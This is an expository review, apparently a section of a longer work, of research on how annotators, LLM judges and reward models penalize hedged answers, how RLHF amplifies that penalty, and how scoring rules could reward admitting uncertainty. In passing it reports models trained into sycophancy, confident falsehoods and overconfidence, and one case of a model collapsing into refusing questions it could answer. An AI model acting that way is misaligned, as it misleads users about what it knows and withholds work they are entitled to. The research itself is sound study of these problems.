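| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Factual errors or faulty output | 14% | 24% |
| Both answers refused, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| One answer refused and the other complied | 5% | 4% |
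| One answer said the task was impossible | 4% | 4% |

Hedging has no category of its own, but it could be part of several others. In one disputed pair of answers, the user had asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed the factors to consider in 356 words. The other was 53 words long and began by saying that the choice depended on personal preference. An annotator who rejected the short answer may have wanted more detail or disliked the hedge.

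Hedges also make an answer longer. An annotator who likes brevity will prefer "The scaphoid" to "I'm not completely sure, but I think it's the scaphoid", and should dislike a long booster just as much. That would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that plain texts beat both hedged and boosted ones.

Annotators' disagreements over refusals are evidence against a simple version of the norm, in which an assistant should never decline to answer. If all the annotators on a project shared that rule, they would tend to reject the same refusals. But most of these refusals were about safety rather than ignorance. In the example closest to an admission of ignorance, a user wrote a garbled sum, "Three x 9 minus s3v3n". One model replied that it was impossible to evaluate, and the other offered an interpretation. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better, although the sum is easy to decipher and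 the first reply was arguably wrong.

### Checking an answer and choosing a favourite

EMBER's annotators ignored hedges, while annotators in the other studies apparently didn't. The most likely reason is that they had different jobs.

| Task | Correct answer supplied | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mark an answer as right or wrong (EMBER) | Yes | None that nine people could reveal |
| Look for factual errors (Hosking and colleagues) | None reported | Annotators missed more errors in assertive answers |
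| Score overall quality (Hosking and colleagues) | None reported | Assertive answers scored higher |
| Choose the better text (Zhou and colleagues) | None reported | Hedged texts won slightly less often |

Annotators who don't have the correct answer can use the AI's confidence as a quick clue to whether it is right, since checking facts takes much longer. When they have to choose a favourite answer, they can also prefer the one without a hedge because it is shorter or more pleasant to read. So people may be able to ignore a hedge and still mark an answer down for it when the task gives them a reason to notice it.

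This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies gave the same people the same answers under both kinds of task. EMBER's small sample could also explain the results, as could the differences in content between the hedged and plain texts in the other studies.

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, ran both kinds of task on the same answers, but used an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, instead of people. They wrote 320 short factual questions and prepared assertive and hedged answers, both right and wrong, in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English). The judge always saw the correct answer.

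When it marked one answer at a time, hedges made almost no difference. It accepted 99.84% of the right answers with assertive wording and 99.92% of those with hedges. The researchers then asked it which of two answers was more correct, with a tie as an option. The table shows its verdicts on 1,280 pairs of each kind.

| Pair | Assertive answer won | Hedged answer won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
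| Both answers wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer right, assertive answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were right, the correct verdict was a tie, but the judge almost always chose the assertive answer. When both were wrong, it usually declared a tie, but it still chose the assertive answer more often than the hedged one. It hardly ever chose a wrong answer over a right one because the wrong one was assertive. Datta and Baitalik point out that an assertive short answer also looks more like the supplied correct answer, which may have helped it win.

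In their pilot of 80 items based on five questions, by contrast, the judge accepted 95% of right answers with assertive wording but only 60% of those with hedges. The researchers then found that some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous. After they rewrote the templates and expanded the test, the difference disappeared. If they had stopped at the pilot, they could have reported a strong bias against hedging in Indian languages when the real problem was bad Hindi. The same risk applies to the comparison by Terranova and colleagues, in which a model wrote the phrases and native speakers did not check all seven languages before annotation began.

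Other LLM judges have penalized hedges even when marking one answer at a time. EMBER tested five models from OpenAI and Meta as judges, all current in 2024 or earlier. The table shows how many of GPT-4's correct answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Plain | Boosted | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
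| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Larger models were generally less affected, although GPT-4o was a clear exception. It did better when choosing between a right and a wrong answer, picking the right one 93.3% of the time when both were worded plainly and 88.3% when only the right one was hedged. This is consistent with wording acting as a tie-breaker, since every pair contained one correct answer. Warning the judges about such phrases, or asking them to reason step by step, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

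Some of this penalty may also be a reaction to clumsy writing. GPT-4o inserted the hedges and boosters, and the researchers edited only a few of the results. In one boosted answer, 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds, a phrase a good editor would reject as awkward, regardless of how confident it sounds.

The effect can still be large enough to reverse a ranking. In a comparison where either, both or neither answer might be right, Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo by 58.6% to 41.4%. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-3.5-turbo's by 77.2% to 22.8%. A developer who used this judge in place of human annotators would collect labels that heavily penalize hedging, regardless of how people in any profession or country view it.

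If people also use wording mainly to break ties, the small average penalty for hedging that Zhou and colleagues found could conceal a larger one in close calls. In many preference pairs, one answer is plainly better and the wording hardly matters, so averaging over all pairs would dilute any dislike of hedges. Researchers could check this by asking people to choose between the answers in matched pairs, with a tie as an option. EMBER's human annotators never had to choose between two answers, and Datta and Baitalik tested no people.

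The difference between checking and choosing also complicates comparisons between professions. An anatomist who grades "It's probably the scaphoid" already knows the answer and is in much the same position as EMBER's annotators. A tax lawyer who doesn't know the answer may take "probably" as a sign that the response is wrong. If the lawyer rejects hedged answers more often than the anatomist does, the reason could be a lack of anatomical knowledge rather than the norms of the legal profession. Researchers could rule this out by telling both annotators the correct answer before asking which wording they prefer.

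## How reward models learn and amplify a penalty on uncertainty

Annotators seem to choose hedged answers only slightly less often than plain ones. Even a small difference in reward scores can nearly eliminate hedging, because training moves the language model towards whichever wording scores higher. A model that only copied the annotators' preference would hedge a little less than before.

### From a slight preference to a rare hedge

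This example uses invented numbers. Annotators compare matched pairs such as "The scaphoid" and "It's probably the scaphoid." Three quarters of them have no preference and choose each wording half the time. The remaining quarter choose the plain wording 70% of the time. Together, they choose it in 55% of comparisons:

0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.55

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that annotators choose one over the other. A reward model that fits these choices scores the plain wording about 0.20 points higher:

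gap = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

How far training then moves the language model depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from its starting version. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best possible result of this training:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If a model can word the same answer in two ways, it follows that:

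new odds of hedging = starting odds × exp(−gap / β)

Suppose the model starts by hedging 30% of its answers, which is odds of 30 to 70.

| β | Training divides the odds of hedging by | Final hedging rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 0.8% |

At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the hedged wording by the ratio of the annotators' choices, 45 to 55. At β = 0.05, it multiplies them by that ratio to the 20th power, the same as repeating the β = 1 step 20 times. The annotators chose the hedged wording in 45% of comparisons, and most of them had no objection to it, but the model ends up using it less than 1% of the time. Doubling the share of annotators who dislike hedges would have about the same effect as halving β.

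A more accurate reward model would not prevent this amplification. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that RLHF can sometimes push a majority preference towards 100% even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result and apply it to models that agree with users' false beliefs. Light training makes a behaviour more common if answers that show it score higher on average. Stronger training gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few hedged answers with exceptional scores could preserve hedging even if hedged answers score worse on average.

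The same researchers analyse a simpler method, in which a system writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the model in the example writes four answers, a hedged one is kept only when all four contain a hedge, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.3 to the fourth power). If the answers differ in nothing else, the size of the gap makes no difference, so a preference of 50.1% would have the same effect as one of 90%.

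### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the reward model learns the annotators' preference exactly and applies the same gap to every question. Real answers differ in more than hedging, so a hedged answer that is more accurate or more complete may score higher than a plain one.

The formula also describes an end point that training may not reach, since developers can stop early and the algorithms only approximate it. β means little on its own because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. The values in the table therefore apply only to scores on the Bradley-Terry scale.

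Shapira and colleagues show that the size of the change also depends on how much the starting model varies its behaviour. If a model hedges only 1% of the time, for example, its hedging rate can fall by at most one percentage point.

The gap also does not show who disliked hedges, because the reward model learns only from the pooled choices. The quarter who disliked them might all be surgeons, all live in one country, or have nothing in common, and the scores would be the same.

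Combining labels before training can widen the reward gap. If a project gives each pair to three randomly chosen annotators and keeps only the majority verdict, the plain wording wins 57.5% of the time instead of 55%. The gap grows to 0.30, and at β = 0.05 training divides the odds of hedging by about 400. Majority voting introduced to remove careless judgements might therefore accidentally strengthen a minority's preference.

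### How reward models score hedged answers

An early test found a large penalty on hedging. Zhou and colleagues gave a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, 183 questions about capital cities, paired with 30 common ways to begin an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those that emphasized certainty 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. The replies contained only the opening words, such as "I think it's", with no city named, so the scores may be a poor guide to how the model scores complete answers.

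*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested complete answers on five reward models, including the same OpenAssistant model. The questions came from four collections covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and mixed reasoning tasks. Each answer had a plain version, "The answer is…", and a version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…"

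They also defined how a reward model that is capable of a task should rank the four possible answers:

right and plain ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

This ranking places a hedged answer below an unhedged one when the answer is right, and above it when the answer is wrong. A language model would do best by hedging only when it was likely to be mistaken.

The reward models did not follow the ranking. Their accuracy at choosing a right answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when only the right answer was hedged. The table shows this drop for each model, and how often the model scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated plainly. That rate should be well above 50%.

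| Reward model | Accuracy lost (points) | Hedged wrong answer scored higher: mathematics | Academic subjects | General knowledge | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% |
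| OpenAssistant | 9.4 | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% |

Skywork-Llama-8B led a public ranking of reward models at the time, but had one of the largest penalties on uncertainty. On mathematics questions, it scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The OpenAssistant model had the smallest penalty, but it was close to guessing on some of these tasks.

AllenAI's model was an exception on the general-knowledge questions, where it usually gave the hedged wrong answer the higher score. Its scores there also varied sensibly with its ability to identify the right answer. It scored the plain version of the right answer higher 84.6% of the time when it could identify that answer, but only 23.5% of the time when it couldn't. The Skywork models usually scored the plain version higher whether or not they could identify the right answer.

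Both answers in each pair had the same content, so worse content can't explain the penalty, though it could in the preference datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched. But the penalty still need not come from a dislike of doubt. Unlike an annotator who sees a matched pair side by side, a reward model scores each answer separately. If hedged answers in its training data were wrong more often, it may have learned to treat "probably" as a sign that the scaphoid is the wrong bone.

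The test also used only one hedge, a long one in the first person. A short or impersonal hedge might receive a smaller penalty, as impersonal wording tended to from Løhre and Teigen's participants.

### Removing one direction inside the model

Fein and colleagues found that they could remove much of the penalty without retraining the reward models. Before a reward model produces a score, it turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain answers, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, p, that points from plain wording towards hedged wording. They then removed whatever part of each new list, h, lay along that direction:

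new h = h − (p · h) p

Here p has length 1, and p · h measures how far h extends along p. For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the new list is (0, 4). The first number, which stood for hedging, is now 0, and the second is unchanged.

After this correction, the average loss of accuracy for hedged right answers fell from between 9.4 and 30.6 points to between −3.6 and 1.8. Reward models still tended to score the plain version higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, but tended to score the hedged version higher where they couldn't. The average result on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

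A single direction accounts for so much of the penalty, which suggests that the reward models treated hedging largely as a surface feature of the text, much like length. The same method failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with users' wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

Another test shows that a correction can go too far. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right and wrong answers and measured how well the highest-scoring label matched the answer's correctness, with a correlation of 1 being a perfect match. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. In the second model, the directions evidently also carried information about which answers deserved confidence. Removing only half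 of each direction left the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B unchanged.

These results come from scoring existing answers. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected reward models. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere. They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported the evidence needed to make that distinction.

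### Confidence stated as a number

The bias also applies to numerical confidence ratings. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each answer and added a random confidence rating to each, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The two models they examined most closely consistently favoured the copy with the high rating, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the answer. One was a reward model and the other was a language model trained directly on preference pairs, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the bias.

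Leng and colleagues then tried two changes to PPO, an algorithm that many developers use to train language models against a reward model. The first change, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on preference pairs, with each answer shown once with a high confidence rating and once with a low one. The reward model learns to score the chosen answer higher when its confidence rating is high, and the rejected answer higher when its rating is low.

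The second change, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores during training. The researchers delete the confidence rating, score the answer without it, and compare the result with a running average of recent scores. They then calculate:

final score = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence runs from 0 to 1. If the running average is 2, the results look like this:

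| Score without the rating | Final score if the model states 9 out of 10 | Final score if it states 2 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

High confidence now raises the reward only when the answer is better than average. Neither method needs a list of correct answers, so both are easy to use, but being better than average is a rough substitute for being right. A well-written wrong answer would still get extra reward for confidence.

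The next table shows the calibration error of Meta's Llama 3 8B model when it answered without first reasoning step by step. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary PPO | PPO with requests for ratings | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
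| Science | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Common misconceptions | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 33.2 |

Both methods reduced the error on all four tests, while accuracy and conversational quality stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. However, even the better method left a gap of 33 points on professional knowledge.

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF makes models overconfident, and they show that models give high confidence ratings more often after training. But ordinary PPO reduced Llama 3 8B's calibration error in nine of the 12 comparisons they report, including all four in the table. One likely reason is that the model also got more answers right, so its high ratings were more often justified. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues that also found better calibration of stated confidence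 scores after RLHF.

The middle column is stronger evidence against the reward model. In that version, the researchers asked for confidence ratings during training and used the unmodified reward model to score them. The error was higher than with ordinary PPO on all four tests, as one would expect if the reward model rewarded high ratings regardless of accuracy.

### Whether reward models copy annotators or exaggerate

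Shapira and colleagues attribute any systematic bias in a reward model to the people who gave the feedback. This has some support in the case of sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes an analysis of human preference data which found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred. If the same were true of hedging, the reward models' penalty on it would be good evidence about annotators.

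Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give reason to doubt it. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon or vagueness, and then rewrite them again to remove it, producing pairs that differed mainly in that feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the scores of four reward models.

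People chose the answer with more jargon 20.9% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 47.5% of the time. The reward models scored vague answers higher about 61% of the time, and their rankings differed from the human majority's choice on more than half of those pairs. Across the five features in the study, having more of a feature had a slight negative correlation with being chosen by people (−0.12) and a positive correlation with being scored higher by reward models (+0.36).

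This looks like exaggeration, but the reward models' training labels also slightly favored jargon. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. On jargon, the reward models were closer to their training labels than to the choices of people in the new test. Jargon in ordinary answers may come with expertise and detail, and annotators may have chosen those answers for the detail. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to reward the jargon itself.

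A penalty on hedging could arise in the same way. If hedged answers were wrong more often, as Zhou and colleagues found when they tested language models, annotators with no opinion about hedging could still teach a reward model to penalize "probably".

The vagueness result is limited evidence about hedging. The human judges were the researchers, because the questions required specialist knowledge, and they knew what the study was about. Vagueness is also different from doubt, since a claim like "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being" is vague but confident. If reward models penalize hedges and favour vague claims, training might teach a language model to avoid commitment by being vague instead of admitting uncertainty, although Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test this.

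The nearest comparison for hedges combines two studies of the OpenAssistant model. In its training data, annotators chose plain texts over hedged ones 52% to 55% of the time. In the test with unfinished replies, the model's scores for plain and hedged openings were 5.89 points apart, which corresponds to a preference of more than 99% under the Bradley-Terry formula. But in Fein and colleagues' test with complete answers, it scored plain right answers above hedged ones only 49% to 79% of the time, depending on the questions. The model may still have exaggerated the annotators' preference, but by much less than the test with unfinished replies implies.

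### What happens to the finished model

Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and found a change in wording that fits the amplification account. When asked to express confidence, the original version and one trained on written examples used more hedges than boosters, while the version trained with RLHF used more boosters. Llama 2 showed a similar reversal, but its released version had gone through both kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

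A more recent experiment by Lamparth and colleagues did not find the effect. They trained a small Llama model with the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B, whose accuracy fell by 27.1 points in Fein and colleagues' test when the right answers were hedged. They set β at 0.02, lower than any value in the invented example. Across four random seeds, the Llama model's expressed confidence was still at its starting level after 600 training steps.

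The model they trained had already gone through post-training, so it may have had little hedging left to remove. The training prompts were also general requests, where other differences between answers could affect the score more than hedging. Either way, a reward model can penalize uncertainty in a test without making the language model more confident.

The result changed when the researchers subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Lamparth and colleagues explain that the model could no longer raise its score by writing more, so training pushed it towards confidence, which the reward model also rewarded. Hedges add length too, so the penalty may have discouraged some of them directly. A developer who tries to shorten a model's answers could end up making it more overconfident,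 even with the same annotators and labels.

Current models still hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones without being asked to, far above the 0.8% in the example. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), so the hedges carried some information, but three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

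The study did not measure the same models before post-training, so the rates can't show how much hedging the training removed. Developers also train models on questions with checkable answers, where no annotator judges the wording. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows that in such training, whether a model says "I don't know" depends on the penalty for wrong answers.

### Whose preference the penalty reflects

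None of these studies links the penalty to the annotators' profession or nationality. The researchers tested finished reward models, which contain no record of who made each choice.

Some of the preferences may not have come directly from people. People and AI systems together selected the training data for the three Skywork models, and one of the four datasets used to train the OpenAssistant model was at least partly synthetic. A reward model trained on the verdicts of LLM judges could also learn their penalty on hedges.

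Reward models can also pick up the style of the language models whose answers they learned from. Fein and colleagues found that scores rose or fell slightly depending on how typical an answer was of a particular language model. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. If the models that wrote the preferred answers rarely hedged, a reward model might penalize hedges partly because they differ from those models' usual style.

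To trace the penalty to a profession, researchers would have to train a separate reward model on each profession's judgements of the same matched pairs, then compare how the models score hedges. If one profession chose plain wording 70% of the time and another 50%, as in the invented example, a hundred independent judgements from each would usually be enough to detect the difference in judgements.

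## Changing how judgements are collected and scored

A developer who wants a model to admit uncertainty can rewrite the annotators' instructions, adjust their scores afterwards, or replace their judgement with a scoring rule. Each correction addresses only some causes of the penalty for admitting uncertainty, so a developer who misjudges the cause may choose one that doesn't help.

### Instructions and "unsure" buttons

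Rewriting the guidelines is the easiest correction, and it helps with annotators who reject "I don't know" only because they were told to put helpfulness first. But a rule to rate an honest admission of ignorance above a wrong guess works only if annotators can tell when a guess is wrong. Such a rule can also make a model hedge too much, as OpenAI's researchers suspected had happened when InstructGPT hedged about what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin.

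An "unsure" button lets annotators avoid forced answers, which can favour unhedged wording even when nobody objects to doubt. It works only if annotators don't lose pay or standing for pressing it, and only for those who notice that they don't know. The developer also has to treat "unsure" as missing information, not as half a vote for each side.

Some people without an opinion will still pick an answer, and a developer can look for them by showing a few items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in the PRISM dataset where one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores were at least 15 points apart. They suggest that even a small set of repeated items would help. But a developer can't use repeated items to find out that one annotator reads "helpful" as "informative" and another reads it as "emotionally supportive", because each will be consistent.

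### Fixed examples that everyone rates

Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes to adjust for people who use the same scale differently. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in the early 2000s, because one person may answer "a lot" where another would answer "a little". Respondents rate themselves and also rate the same short descriptions of invented people. In one comparison, Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did. The order reversed when the researchers compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the invented people.

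For annotators, the fixed examples would be answers. Suppose three annotators in different countries score the same poor, adequate and good answers out of ten, all unhedged. They then score a hedged answer, "It's probably the scaphoid."

| Annotator | Poor | Adequate | Good | Hedged answer | Where the hedged answer falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 | Between poor and adequate |
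| Daniel | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | Between poor and adequate |
| Elena | 5 | 7 | 9 | 4 | Below poor |

Elena ranks the hedged answer lower than Clara and Daniel do. Daniel gives it the lowest raw score, but he scores every answer three points lower than Clara does, and they rank the hedged answer in the same place.

The method assumes that annotators use the scale the same way for the fixed examples as for everything else, and that they agree on how good each fixed example is. The second assumption could easily fail between professions, since an anatomist may find the "adequate" answer poor. It could also fail between languages if a translation is clumsy, like the Hindi sentences in Datta and Baitalik's pilot.

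The fixed examples also have to be free of hedges. If the "adequate" answer contained one, Elena would mark that answer down too, and the correction would hide the dislike of hedges that the researchers were looking for. Used properly, the method removes differences in how raters use the scale but keeps the effect of a norm, which becomes easier to see. It doesn't apply directly to preference pairs, because choosing between two answers doesn't involve a scale.

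### Estimating each annotator's leaning

For preference pairs, researchers can give every annotator a separate number, b, for how far that person leans towards plain wording. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes:

P(annotator chooses the plain answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(quality gap + b)))

In a matched pair the quality gap is zero, so only b matters. In the earlier example, three quarters of annotators had no preference and the rest chose plain wording 70% of the time. An ordinary reward model scores plain wording 0.20 points higher for everyone. The new formula gives annotators with no preference a b of 0 and the others a b of 0.85, which is the natural logarithm of 0.70/0.30.

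Such estimates need a lot of data. If 25 of a hundred annotators lean towards plain wording and the other 75 have no preference, and each judges 20 matched pairs, about 15 of the 25 will choose the plain wording at least 14 times. About four of the 75 will do the same by chance. Researchers can steady the estimates by pulling each one towards the average for the annotator's profession or country. But country explained only a few per cent of the variation between people in the studies described earlier, so a national average would be a poor estimate for most individuals.

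Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* that most disagreement has systematic causes, such as ambiguity, rather than carelessness. They review models that use annotators' identities, backgrounds or explanations. Because many projects lack this information, they also tested whether language models could predict how a group of people would split. On the items that divided people most, models that had learned to reason by training on questions with checkable answers predicted the split better than comparable RLHF models in only 18% of comparisons. A developer who uses such a model as a judge in place of people may therefore miss where people disagree.

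Developers can estimate an annotator's leaning without following it, which answers the objection that modelling each annotator preserves a penalty developers ought to remove. Once they know each b, they can compute the final score with the user's own leaning, the average, or zero for everyone. The data don't determine which to use, because the choice depends on what the model should do. Following a preference for short answers is harmless, but if the model learns that surgeons dislike "probably", it may give them confident answers that it has no basis for, which could injure a patient.

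Ghafouri and colleagues think personalization may be appropriate where annotators' values differ, but they would rewrite the criteria if annotators had merely interpreted them differently.

Setting b to zero stops the reward model from penalizing hedges, but it gives the language model no reason to hedge wrong answers more often than right ones. That requires a score that depends on whether the answer was right.

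### A score that makes "I don't know" worth saying

Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when q is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only above the threshold. With t at 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points.

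| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 80% | 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.6 | "I don't know" |

Under ordinary right-or-wrong marking, t is 0 and a wrong answer loses no marks. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

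This score doesn't depend on any annotator's taste, so professional and national norms don't affect it. But it requires a question with a known answer and a threshold that suits the stakes. The threshold should be higher for a question about a drug dose than for one in a pub quiz. A hedged answer, such as "It's probably the scaphoid", is also scored the same as an unhedged one.

### Exams as a rival explanation

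Right-or-wrong marking may be why language models guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models that "hallucinate", or state plausible falsehoods as fact, to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing. Of ten widely used tests of language models that the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking guide suggested that an admission of ignorance might score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so guessing can spread even if no annotator prefers it.

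The same researchers argue that the guessing begins earlier, when a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this phase, even if the text contains no errors.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. The journal version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tries this with 4,326 short factual questions on four models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and says it doesn't know if the two answers disagree.

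When the questions didn't mention scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the questions stated a 1-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and helped the other three models too. Without the safeguard, all four models withheld more answers as the stated penalty rose, but their average scores were still below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

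The experiment shows that accuracy scores can discourage a useful safeguard. The researchers trained no models, so it doesn't show how much of models' guessing comes from developers pursuing such scores. They also list human feedback among the methods that reduce hallucination, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that annotators cause the problem.

The two explanations are compatible, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) includes both, but they account for different behaviour. Exam scoring explains why a model guesses instead of saying "I don't know", even if every annotator approves of admitting ignorance. It doesn't explain a preference for "The scaphoid" over "It's probably the scaphoid", because a marker who checks only the bone gives both full marks. That preference more likely comes from annotators or reward models.

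### Training with a penalty for errors

Telling a model about a penalty may not make it respond sensibly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which how researchers offered the option not to answer mattered more than the size of the penalty. In one experiment, an explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama-3-8B stop answering most questions. Several teams have therefore built the penalty into training.

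A method called TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50% for every question. In an earlier attempt to train one model to follow many different thresholds, the model behaved the same whatever threshold the prompt stated.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced much of that failure to a common training algorithm. The algorithm scores several answers to the same question, subtracts their average score from each and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers are wrong and four say "I don't know", which scores 0. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the average is −1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the adjusted scores are −1 and +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and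 the standard deviation is 4.5, so the division removes the difference between the two penalties and the adjusted scores are again −1 and +1.

He and colleagues left out the division and scaled the scores to stop the largest penalties from dominating. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 30,000 questions with thresholds from 0 to 0.9. When they raised the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of test questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 57.4%, close to the 58.2% of a model trained in the ordinary way.

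Even so, 81% is below the highest threshold of 90%. On one set of obscure factual questions, accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the threshold, almost the same gap as after ordinary training. The model had learned to abstain more often, but not to identify which obscure questions it would answer incorrectly.

### When the model stops answering

Penalties can also stop a model from answering questions it could get right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a small Qwen model on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. Across the 500 easy questions they tracked, the model's median probability of attempting an answer fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time.

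The hard questions caused the collapse. Losing points on them made the model less likely to answer anything, including the easy questions. Once it had almost stopped answering, it rarely earned the points that would have reinforced answering easy ones. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model faded at the same time. In a control run that removed the hard questions' effect on the reward, the model kept answering the easy ones. A developer could miss the problem because the average score rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering.

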